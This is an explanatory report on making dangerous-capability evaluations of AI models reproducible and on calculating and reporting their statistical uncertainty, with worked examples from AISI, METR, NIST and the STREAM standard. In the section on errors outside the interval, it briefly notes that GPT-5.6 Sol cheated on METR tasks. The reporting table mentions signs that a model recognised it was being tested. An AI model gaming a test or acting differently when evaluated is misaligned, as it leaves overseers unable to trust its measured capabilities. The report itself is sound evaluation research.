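Sarkar ranked the eight models by how consistently they listed the same rules and conditions. Average overlap between two answers to the same request ranged from 39% for the least consistent model to 96% for the most consistent. Some prompts had been tested in several rounds, so Sarkar had to decide which round to count. It is reasonable to count either the round with the larger time budget or the earliest round, but switching between them changed the results of four of the eight models. The share of cases in which a model gave the same list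 every time fell from 27.6% to 20.5%.

Sarkar tested whether the ranking depended on the particular prompts by drawing 10,000 new samples from them and ranking the models on each. The least consistent model stayed last in 99% of the usable samples. The top two each kept their place in only 68%, so the study did not establish which model was most consistent.

One earlier finding had to be withdrawn entirely. Sarkar had concluded that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible through the hosting service. The audit found that Sarkar's software timed out after 60 seconds and recorded a connection failure. The time limit probably affected models that reason at length before answering, but nobody can confirm this because the service no longer offers the models. Rerunning the test with the same limit would have reproduced the mistaken finding. In a dangerous capability evaluation, a fault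 like this could make the most capable reasoning models look harmless.

Consistency also differs from accuracy. One Mistral model was slightly more consistent than a smaller one but found only 84% of the labelled items, while the smaller model found 94%. Similarly, a dangerous capability test with a wrong answer key may give the same wrong score every time.

The study covers a specialised task and is the work of a single researcher, so it cannot show how common these problems are in other evaluations. It does show the value of keeping raw outputs, because Sarkar had saved 293 of them and could reanalyse the results after half the models were no longer available.

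### Reproducing dangerous capability results

None of these studies measured how often dangerous capability results reproduce, and no overall rate exists. The figures from software engineering are a poor substitute because university researchers often lose access to the models they used, whereas a frontier developer controls its own model and can preserve its test set-up. But a developer also has commercial reasons to prefer a low score, and outsiders can seldom see its tests.

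Outside evaluators often run different tests instead of reproducing the developer's results. METR, for example, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its own suite of software tasks. Its results could support or challenge OpenAI's conclusion about the model, but could not show whether OpenAI's scores were correct. Agreement between different tests is stronger evidence for a conclusion than a successful reproduction, but a reproduction is better at finding faults in a particular test.

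Government institutes and other evaluators can also organise a joint testing exercise, in which several teams run the same test on the same model and compare results. The teams could find the causes of any disagreement by working in stages:

1. Each team grades the same set of recorded answers. Any differences must come from the grading.
2. Each team runs the model in the same harness. This adds differences from sampling and servers.
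3. Each team builds its own harness. This adds differences in elicitation and test design.

The teams need enough runs at each stage to tell a real disagreement from chance. If their scores vary as much as those on LiveMCPBench, two teams that each run the test once will differ by more than ten points by chance about one time in five. If each team averages five runs, that would happen about one time in 300.

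Agreement between teams can still be misleading if they all use the same faulty software. The European Commission's Code encourages developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, which saves money and makes reproduction easier. Sharing also increases the risk that one fault will affect many companies' results. At least one team in a joint exercise should therefore build its own harness, even if the others share one.

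### Hazardous and secret tests

Researchers usually make a result reproducible by publishing everything another team would need to repeat the work. Publishing a biology test would contaminate it and might help attackers, so evaluators need ways to let others check the result while keeping the questions private.

The Code suggests that developers give the AI Office their evaluation data and code, along with documentation of the methods, computing environment and elicitation techniques. Officials can then look for faults that would not be visible in a published summary. To confirm the result, the Office would also need expert staff, access to the exact model version and enough computing power to run the test.

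*Independent reruns.* An outside team with suitable security can run the developer's test itself. It should decide in advance how far its score may differ from the developer's and still count as a match. It should also record its own score before it sees the developer's, because people tend to look harder for mistakes when a result surprises them. The Code tells developers to give evaluators past results where appropriate, but the developer could hand these over after the outside team has submitted its score.

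*Sealed test sets.* An evaluator can keep the questions secret from the developer and report only the scores and a general description of the test. When the developer hosts the model, the questions pass through its servers. The Code addresses this by forbidding developers to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' express permission. Outsiders also need assurance that the evaluator has not changed the questions between runs, so the evaluator could publish a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the whole test set that would change if anyone altered a single question. A matching hash shows that the questions are the same but not whether they are good, so a second trusted organisation should be able to inspect them.

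All three methods depend on someone preserving the set-up. The Code requires developers to keep documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. This includes a detailed description of the model's evaluations and their results, but not the model itself. To repeat a test years later, an evaluator would need the same model version, harness and grader. If the model is gone, evaluators can still reanalyse its recorded answers. But a model's successful answers on a biology test may be more dangerous than the questions, so whoever stores them will need to protect them at least as well as the test itself.

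## How uncertainty in a result is calculated

Suppose a model scores 70% on a test of hazardous knowledge, and its developer has set the capability threshold at 75%. The model may still be above the threshold, because another run or a different set of questions would have given a different score. An interval shows how far the score could plausibly be from the quantity it estimates.

The usual calculation starts with the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value when chance is the only source of error. A 95% confidence interval normally extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If evaluators repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value.

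Evaluators therefore have to decide what counts as the "true value". In its general guide to measurement uncertainty, NIST, the US government's measurement institute, advises scientists to start by defining the property they intend to measure, and then to model how their observations depend on it.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two things an AI test score can estimate, benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed questions in the test. It is uncertain only because the model may answer the same question differently next time. Generalized accuracy is how well the model would do on all potential questions similar to those in the test, so its uncertainty also depends on which questions the designers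 happened to include.

For example, a model might attempt 100 questions five times each. If it always solves 60 of them, never solves 20, and solves the other 20 half the time, its accuracy is 70%.

For benchmark accuracy, only the 20 unpredictable questions contribute any error. A single answer to one of them has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and averaging five answers divides that by five. The standard error is

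√(20 × 0.25 / 5) / 100 = 0.01, or 1 percentage point

For generalized accuracy, the differences between questions count too. The variance of the model's success rates across the 100 questions is 0.16. The average variance of a single answer to a given question is 0.05, which five runs reduce to 0.01. The standard error is

√((0.16 + 0.01) / 100) ≈ 0.041, or about 4 points

Someone who treated all 500 answers as independent would get √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.020, or about 2 points.

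| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 1.0 points | 68% to 72% |
| 500 answers treated as independent | 2.0 points | 66% to 74% |
| Generalized accuracy | 4.1 points | 62% to 78% |

The 2-point figure is too large for benchmark accuracy, because 80 of the questions have a predictable outcome, and too small for generalized accuracy, because five answers to one question give little information about other questions. For estimating generalized accuracy, the 500 answers are only about as informative as 124 independent ones.

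An evaluator who wants to know whether a rerun on the same questions matches the original needs the error for benchmark accuracy. A safety case usually needs generalized accuracy, since attackers won't limit themselves to the test questions. In this example, only the interval for generalized accuracy includes the 75% threshold. Extra runs would barely narrow that interval, because the standard error would still be 4.0 points with unlimited runs, but four times as many questions would halve its width.

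Keller and colleagues applied the distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy to 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the study, evaluators often report one accuracy figure without saying which kind they mean. A common shortcut is to divide the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. This gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but much too wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so whether a new model is judged stronger can depend on which kind the evaluator chose.

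### Related questions and paired comparisons

Many tests contain groups of related questions, such as several about the same experiment. A model that misunderstands the experiment may get them all wrong, so five such questions provide less information than five unrelated ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed that evaluators borrow a correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error:

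SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*) ]

SE is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of questions, *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores on two different questions in the same group, and *s̄* is the average score. The sum runs over every such pair in every group, counting each pair in both orders. If the model tends to do well or badly on whole groups, the sum is positive and the error grows. If scores within a group are unrelated, the sum is close to zero.

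Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only about 10%. Repeated answers to one question also form a group, so the formula gives about 4 points for the 500 answers in the worked example, instead of the mistaken 2.

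Comparisons between models call for a different correction. When two models take the same test, they often find the same questions hard, and that shared difficulty cancels out when an evaluator subtracts one score from the other on each question. The standard error of the difference is

SE(difference) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B)

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions.

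Suppose a new model scores 70% and its safe reference model scores 62%, each with a standard error of 4.1 points, and the correlation between their scores is 0.6. If the developer ignores the correlation, the standard error of the difference is 5.8 points and the interval runs from −3 to +19. The developer could then report no significant difference and, in a relative assessment, conclude that the new model is as safe as the reference model. If the developer includes the correlation, the standard error is 3.7 points and the interval runs from about +1 to +15, so the new model appears to be more capable.

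Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature just to reduce the error. For example, a model might take a true/false test on which its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across the questions, from one third to 1. Its expected score is 67%. At zero temperature it always gives its more probable answer, and its expected score rises to 75%. This removes the run-to-run variation, but the evaluator is no longer measuring the model's performance at the original temperature.

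### Small samples

The intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, but dangerous capability evaluations often have few results. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 sets of test results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and a known true accuracy, and counted how often different kinds of interval contained that accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% interval based on the normal distribution contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so even less often. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing results, also performed poorly.

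The normal approximation is least reliable near 0% and 100%, which is a problem for inability arguments because they rest on low scores. If a model fails every task, the estimated standard error of its score is zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model could never succeed. The rule of three avoids this mistake.

Bowyer and colleagues discuss three alternatives for a simple success rate:

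- The *Wilson interval* contains every true rate that is reasonably compatible with the observed score. It calculates the standard error from each possible true rate instead of from the observed one, so it never shrinks to nothing.
- The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact probabilities. It contains the truth at least 95% of the time, but is usually wider than it needs to be.
- A *Bayesian credible interval* starts from a prior. If all rates are equally likely beforehand, then after *S* successes in *N* attempts the probabilities follow a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *N* − *S*) distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95% of it.

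A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the prior. People often read confidence intervals this way too, but a confidence level is how often the method's intervals would contain the true rate over many repeated samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents software for small evaluations, uses confidence intervals but acknowledges that Bayesian statements are closer to how practitioners interpret them.

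Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single score. For grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups was accurate at every sample size, and Miller's clustered standard error failed on small tests. The simulations favoured the Bayesian methods because the true accuracies came from the distribution those methods assumed. When the researchers changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than intervals based on the normal distribution.

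They disagree with Miller less than the title suggests, because they accept the normal approximation for tests with thousands of questions, and Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. But few dangerous capability tests are that large.

### Three completions in ten, then six

AISI's results on its cyber range The Last Ones are an example of where small-sample methods help. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was the first to complete all 32 steps of the simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's announcement as quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

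| Version | Completions | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% |
| May | 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% |

The intervals are wide enough to matter to an attacker. At a true success rate of 11%, an attacker would need about nine attempts on average for one success, and at 60% fewer than two. One success is enough to show that the model can complete the range at all, so that is not in doubt.

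Fisher's exact test can help assess whether chance explains the doubling of the success rate. With the total fixed at nine completions in 20 attempts, it calculates how often chance would divide them between the two versions at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 if both versions were equally capable. The result is *p* ≈ 0.37, well above the usual cut-off of 0.05. This non-significant result does not show that the versions are equal. An interval for the difference, calculated with a method that Bowyer and colleagues mention as better suited to small samples, runs from a 12-point fall in the success rate to a 60-point rise.

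A Bayesian analysis of the same counts that treats all success rates as equally likely beforehand gives a probability of about 90% that the newer version has the higher rate. This is compatible with the *p*-value, because the two figures measure different things. The newer version's results on a second range, Cooling Tower, also suggest an improvement. It solved that range in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before.

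The test had too little statistical power to detect even a large improvement reliably. If the true completion rates were 30% and 60%, Fisher's test would give a significant result only about 12% of the time with ten attempts per version. After 3 completions in 10 attempts in April, the difference would have been significant only with 9 or 10 completions in May. An 80% chance of detecting the improvement would take between 40 and 50 attempts per version. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in April, so that many attempts could use more than four billion tokens per version.

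Miller gives a formula for planning comparisons on question sets. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *δ* at the usual significance level, evaluators need about

*n* = 7.85 × (*ω*² + *σ*_A²/*K*_A + *σ*_B²/*K*_B) / *δ*²

questions. Here *ω*² is the variance between questions in the gap between the models' true success rates, *σ*² is each model's average variance on the same question, and *K* is the number of answers per question. In Miller's illustration, with no run-to-run variation and *ω*² = 1/9, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 questions. In another, with 198 questions, increasing the answers from one to ten per question reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to under 8. Repeated runs help here because the models' answers vary a great deal from run to run.

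Partial progress can also be more informative than a count of completions. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in April, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. But an analyst cannot treat ten attempts at 32 steps as 320 independent results, because a model that gets stuck halfway also misses the later steps. The right unit for calculating uncertainty is the attempt, just as it is the group when questions are related.

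More attempts on The Last Ones would not show how often the model could break into other networks. The intervals in the table describe the uncertainty in something like benchmark accuracy on a single item. AISI had a sample of two ranges from which to estimate generalized accuracy.

### Mixed and hierarchical models

When evaluators have results from many models or many kinds of task, they can fit one statistical model to all of them. Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models, which in a simple form look like this:

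log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *d*

The probability that an AI model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability and on how easy the question is. The analysis is called "mixed" because it estimates a separate ability for each AI model but treats the questions' easiness as random draws from a bell curve. The NIST study used results from all 22 AI models to estimate how easy each question was, and its intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower than those from simple averages.

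The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple form above assumes that the same questions are relatively hard for every AI model, which may be false for a model with special training in virology. NIST points out that evaluators can partly check such assumptions against the data.

The method can also find differences that an average score doesn't show. The models scored roughly 83% on each of two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one on reading tables and one on judging logical arguments. Their answers to the same question were more consistent on the tables than on the arguments, but their scores varied more from one question to another. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A developer should therefore be cautious about concluding that a model lacks expert ability because it failed questions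 labelled "expert".

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at AISI, proposes a Bayesian method for evaluations with several levels, such as repeated attempts at tasks that belong to different subject areas. It uses hierarchical models, which estimate all the levels together so that subjects share information (partial pooling). This moves each subject's estimate part of the way towards the overall average (shrinkage), and moves it further when the subject has little data.

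Suppose a model solves all four tasks in one subject and about half the tasks in the others. Its raw score for that subject is 100%, but four tasks are too few to make that figure believable. If the results from the other subjects are treated as a Beta(5, 5) prior, the pooled estimate is (5 + 4) / (10 + 4), or about 64%. This is usually a better prediction than the raw score. In a dangerous capability evaluation, however, pooling could hide exceptional ability in one hazardous field, so evaluators should also look at the unpooled score.

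Hierarchical models also prevent the largest test from dominating an overall score. Luettgau and colleagues had 1,257 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on coding and 6,768 on reasoning, with estimated accuracies of 47% and 84%. Averaging all the answers gives about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate was midway between the two accuracies.

For agent tasks, the researchers analysed GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that four models attempted ten times each at one or more levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed. An ordinary binomial model fits this pattern poorly, so they used a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate. The pattern is also a reason to spend a limited budget on more tasks before adding attempts at each one.

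Luettgau and colleagues argue that developers need probabilities to apply capability thresholds sensibly. If the threshold is 25%, few people would call a score of 24.9% harmless and one of 25.1% dangerous. A Bayesian analysis can instead give the probability that the model is above the threshold. In the worked example, with a flat prior, the probability that the model's generalized accuracy exceeds 75% is about 11%.

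Their rule for comparing two models is less convincing. They treat models as different if their intervals don't overlap, and as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely within the wider one. If one model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and another in 35 of 100, the intervals are roughly 10% to 60% and 26% to 45%. By this rule the models are equivalent, although the first could be far more capable. Small samples produce wide intervals, so anyone using the rule can mistake a lack of data for evidence of equivalence, a problem that an equivalence test avoids.

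*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a later study, compared the hierarchical approach with ordinary intervals and two kinds of bootstrap, and its results support the approach in general. Estimates of how much reasoning effort helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data with a hierarchical model than with a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. The researchers also contribute to the HiBayES software, so an independent comparison would be useful. Hierarchical models normally require evaluators to know which questions belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, by Llewellyn and Gray, offers a way to find the groups automatically from the similarity of the prompts.

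### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons also come from a fitted model. For each AI model, METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success to the time *t* that a task takes a skilled person:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp[−*b* (log *h* − log *t*)])

When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. The number *b* sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. To calculate an interval, METR uses a bootstrap that resamples families of related tasks, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task. METR refits the curve to each resample and takes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval.

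METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is more than six times the lower, or about 2.7 doublings. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites a METR figure that horizons have doubled roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, the interval spans nearly a year of progress.

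The interval extends further upwards than downwards because the test has few long tasks. If a model passes most of them, there are too few failures to show where its curve falls to 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 helped lower the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated.

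METR has also examined how much the results depend on the method of analysis. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) discusses a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is small compared with an interval as wide as Mythos Preview's. Earlier models' horizons fell by less, so the correction also affects the estimated speed of progress, which a reader could not tell from any one model's interval. METR found that other reasonable ways of fitting the data mostly gave results within the published intervals, and that the choice of tasks mattered more.

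Critics have argued that the intervals are too wide to be useful. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* points out that those for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the second model is clearly more capable. The criticism is fair when the aim is a precise horizon for one model, but weaker when comparing two, because much of each interval reflects the choice of tasks, which both models share. A paired analysis might separate the two models even though their intervals overlap.

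### Errors outside the interval

All these intervals describe sampling error, the variation that comes from using a limited number of questions, tasks or attempts. They don't account for errors that push every result in the same direction, such as weak elicitation, leaked questions or a faulty grader.

More data can make such an error harder to notice, because the result looks more precise while the error remains. Suppose weak prompts lower the score in the worked example by five points. With 100 questions and a standard error of 4.1 points, a 95% interval would still contain the model's properly elicited accuracy about 77% of the time. With 1,000 questions, the standard error would fall to 1.3 points, and the interval would contain that accuracy only about 3% of the time.

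METR's results contain examples of both kinds of error. The standard interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, 5 to 40 hours, excludes both estimates that METR got by treating the model's cheating differently. METR had also measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite and estimated the rest. If those estimates are generally too long, the horizons will be too, and resampling the tasks will not correct them. In a note for METR (2026), one of the method's main developers thought that many people overstated the precision of the measurements.

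Generalized accuracy has a similar gap, because its interval assumes that the designers drew their questions at random from a larger population, and Bean and colleagues found that few designers do this.

Trends can also change. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the next two models AISI reported on, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. An interval around the first estimate would have reflected the scatter of past results, but not the possibility that progress would speed up.

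Evaluators can include some of these errors in the calculation by running the test with several harnesses or graders and adding the differences as another level in a hierarchical model. For an inability argument, though, the result with the best harness matters more than the average.

Where evaluators can't vary the cause of an error, they can estimate a range for the error and include it in the analysis. Suppose they believe that better elicitation would raise the 70% score by anything from 0 to 20 points, with every value equally likely. The central estimate becomes 80%. The range has a standard deviation of 5.8 points. Combining this with the sampling error of 4.1 points gives √(4.1² + 5.8²) ≈ 7.1 points, so the approximate 95% interval is 66% to 94%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the judgement about elicitation, which the evaluators would have to support with evidence from earlier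 models.

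## What an adequate report must disclose

A developer might write that its new model scored 58% on a virology test and therefore lacks expert-level laboratory skill. To check this claim, an outside expert would first want to know what human virologists score on the same test, because 58% could be far below their level or far above it. The expert would also need to know how many questions the test had, who wrote the answer key, how the developer graded the answers, which version of the model was tested, what prompts and tools the model had, and how often the model refused to answer. The developer would have to explain why a score of 58% is low enough to rule out the skill, and say whether it chose the cutoff before it saw the score.

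If developers publish such details, they usually do so in the model report (also called a model card or system card) that accompanies a new model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that these reports often look like scientific papers but leave out basic details of method, and they propose a standard for what a report should contain.

### The STREAM standard

STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". The first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capability, although its designers think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. They started from a checklist that Righetti had written for an earlier review of such tests. Three of the designers extended it independently, and the team then merged their drafts. The team revised the merged draft after comments from 23 experts in government,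 civil society, universities and AI companies, and clarified the wording after five people tried a near-final version on two model reports.

The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. A developer gets half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and a full point for also giving all or most of the further details. Only information in the model report counts, so if a benchmark's designers published a human baseline elsewhere, the developer has to repeat it in the report.

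For each test, the report must name the capability measured and the threat it bears on, including the type of attacker. It must also state which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability, and whether the developer set those thresholds in advance. In one of the standard's invented examples, a developer registers beforehand that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would rule out expert troubleshooting skill, while a higher score would only call for more testing. The report must also include at least one question with a sample answer, redacted if necessary, and state whether the question is typical.

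The developer must report the number of questions in the test, the answer format, the scoring method and any departure from the test designers' recommended method. It must also disclose who wrote the answer key and who checked it. If people graded the answers, the developer must report their qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed with each other. If a model graded the answers, the developer must name it, give the instructions it received and report any comparison with human graders.

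The developer must disclose how it elicited the model's capabilities, including the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing limits. It must also state which version it tested, how that version differs from the released one, which safeguards were active, and any attempts to bypass them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing versions both with and without safeguards, partly because removing safeguards can damage a model. In one OpenAI model card, the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests than the version without them.

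An adequate report gives the mean and maximum results, which are usually the most informative figures. The maximum matters because a single dangerous answer could do harm even if the average answer is useless. The report also includes a measure of uncertainty. It gives the results under other conditions, such as with more tools, or states that the developer did not test any.

*Baselines.* For a human baseline, the developer must report how many people took the test, their expertise, how they were recruited, their scores, and the time, resources and incentives they had. A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison. If models are compared only with their predecessors, each can look only slightly more capable than the last while the absolute level of capability becomes dangerous, a risk McCaslin and colleagues call ratcheting.

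To explain how it interpreted the results, the developer must state its overall conclusion, which evidence mattered most, and what results would have changed its mind. It must also predict how much the model will improve over the next three to six months with better elicitation, report how long its safety team had to consider the results before release, and describe any notable disagreements.

A STREAM score measures the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation. A developer can get full marks for a badly designed test if the report lets readers see the test's flaws, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

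### What STREAM requires on uncertainty

To meet the minimum, a developer must report a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval or standard error, beside its main result, and state the confidence level if it uses an interval. For full credit, it must also give the number of runs behind each figure, include an uncertainty measure for human baselines, and present the uncertainty in the text, a table or a clearly labelled graph. The developer may choose the statistical method but should explain an unusual choice.

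This leaves a gap, because a developer does not have to state what its interval covers. The standard's own model answer shows the problem. An invented model scores 47.3% on average over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Variation between runs alone would give a margin of

1.96 × 8.2 / √10 ≈ 5.1 points

which is almost exactly the margin shown. The interval therefore seems to describe benchmark accuracy, or how the model would do on the same questions again. It would probably be wider for generalized accuracy, which safety cases usually need. A developer who copied this example would satisfy the criterion, but a reader could easily mistake the interval for a statement about virology questions in general.

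STREAM also has no separate criterion for reporting the uncertainty in the difference between two models' results. Relative assessments depend on this uncertainty, and readers cannot work it out from two separate intervals.

### Three model reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. These were among the most detailed reports available at the time. The companies published them between April and June 2025, before STREAM came out, so the comparison shows what developers chose to disclose, not whether they complied with the standard.

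For most evaluations, two researchers independently checked each criterion and wrote down their reasons. For the Gemini report, only one did so at first. All three researchers then discussed every judgement, voted on the few where they still disagreed, and sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment. The procedure was careful, but all three had also helped to write STREAM. Their paper also does not report how often the first two judgements differed, although STREAM requires this kind of figure from developers who use human graders.

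The comparison counts 23 criteria instead of 28, apparently because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders. At least one report met 16 of the 23 at least in part, and eight in full. Reporting on individual evaluations was much worse, even counting criteria met only in part. The Gemini report met no more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any evaluation, and the Claude report no more than 11 of 23. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk.

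All three companies had used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline but no intervals. No report therefore showed both how the model compared with virologists and how much of the gap could be due to chance. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Gemini's results on six tests, the model scored higher than the experts on three, and the differences on the other three were plausibly within the margin of error. They caution that the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model had.

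The answer format also affected what readers could learn about o3. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct option per question. In the harder format that SecureBio later recommended, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but readers also needed a warning that the easier test might be saturated.

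No report met the remaining seven criteria. The most notable omissions were example questions, full details of elicitation, and an explanation of which results would have overturned the developer's conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but did not explain how a different combination of results would have changed its overall judgement.

One of Anthropic's tests was a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge. Without an example, readers could not tell whether the questions required planning or only recall of facts. They could still use the number of questions to estimate the uncertainty in a score. If a model answered 23 of 33 correctly, the 95% Wilson interval would run from about 53% to 83%, which is usually too wide to show whether the model had crossed a threshold.

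Three reports from a single spring cannot show how developers report today. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

### What other standards require

The Model Report under the European Commission's Code of Practice is written mainly for the EU's AI Office. Measure 7.3 of the Code covers the documentation of risk analysis and safeguards, and requires five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. This is a better check than the single example STREAM requires, because a developer that really draws samples at random cannot pick flattering ones.

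Five samples are enough to reveal a common grading fault, but probably not a rare one. If the grader wrongly marked half of all answers, five samples would have a 97% chance of including at least one mistake. If it wrongly marked one answer in ten, the chance would fall to 41%, and the Office would need 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a mistake. The Office can get more samples by using its power to demand information.

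The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* also requires developers to describe the limits of their safeguards and outline how they plan to develop the model over the next six months. They must attach any available reports from external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or justify not having used any. They must update the report if later findings materially undermine a test's external validity, and with it the case for accepting the risk. With some exceptions, they must update reports on the most capable models at least every six months.

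The AI Office receives the report with no redactions except those national security laws require. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. An independent expert may therefore see less under the Code than under STREAM, even though the Office sees more.

The US agency NIST is preparing voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The July 2026 best practices of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science build on NIST AI 800-2 and still link to its initial draft.

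RAND has published preliminary suggestions for rigorous evaluations of general-purpose models. As McCaslin and colleagues summarise them, evaluators should register their analysis in advance, specify their prompting techniques and computing budgets, and give baseline scores.

The best practices of the International Network (AAIMES) cover how to run a test but not how to interpret the results. The Network's members address reporting in a separate post, *What information should AI evaluators share?* The table compares the requirements and recommendations most relevant to uncertainty.

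| | STREAM | EU Code | Network's best practices | Network's reporting advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Number of questions used, total in the test, and how the developer chose a subset | Enough questions, as one way to show internal validity | Power analysis where possible | Detailed description of the dataset, where safe |
| Intervals | An interval or similar measure, with its confidence level | General duty to show that results are accurate | Standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals | Confidence intervals for almost all evaluations |
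| Reruns | Number of runs behind each figure | Repeats under varied conditions, as one way to show internal validity | Several trials per question, with the number recorded | Enough detail for others to replicate the test, where feasible |
| Elicitation | Prompts, sampling, tools, fine-tuning and computing limits | At least state-of-the-art elicitation, with evaluation strategies on record | Settings tried and discarded, and reasons for the final choice | Model version, settings and prompts |
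| Limitations | Limits of each test, notable uncertainties and disagreements | Conditions under which the safety justification would fail | What the test leaves out, and any signs that the model recognised it | Limits on interpretation, sources of error and conflicts of interest |

The reporting advice is clearer than STREAM about what a confidence interval should cover. It defines the interval as the range of scores expected if evaluators repeated the test with different but similar questions, which makes it an interval for generalized accuracy. For a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, it gives a range from 74% to 89%, close to the Wilson interval.

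Its advice on comparing models is less helpful. It warns that a score of 87 may not be better than one of 83 because the intervals overlap, which is reasonable when readers have only the two scores. But if both models took the same test, a paired comparison may reveal a difference even when the separate intervals overlap.

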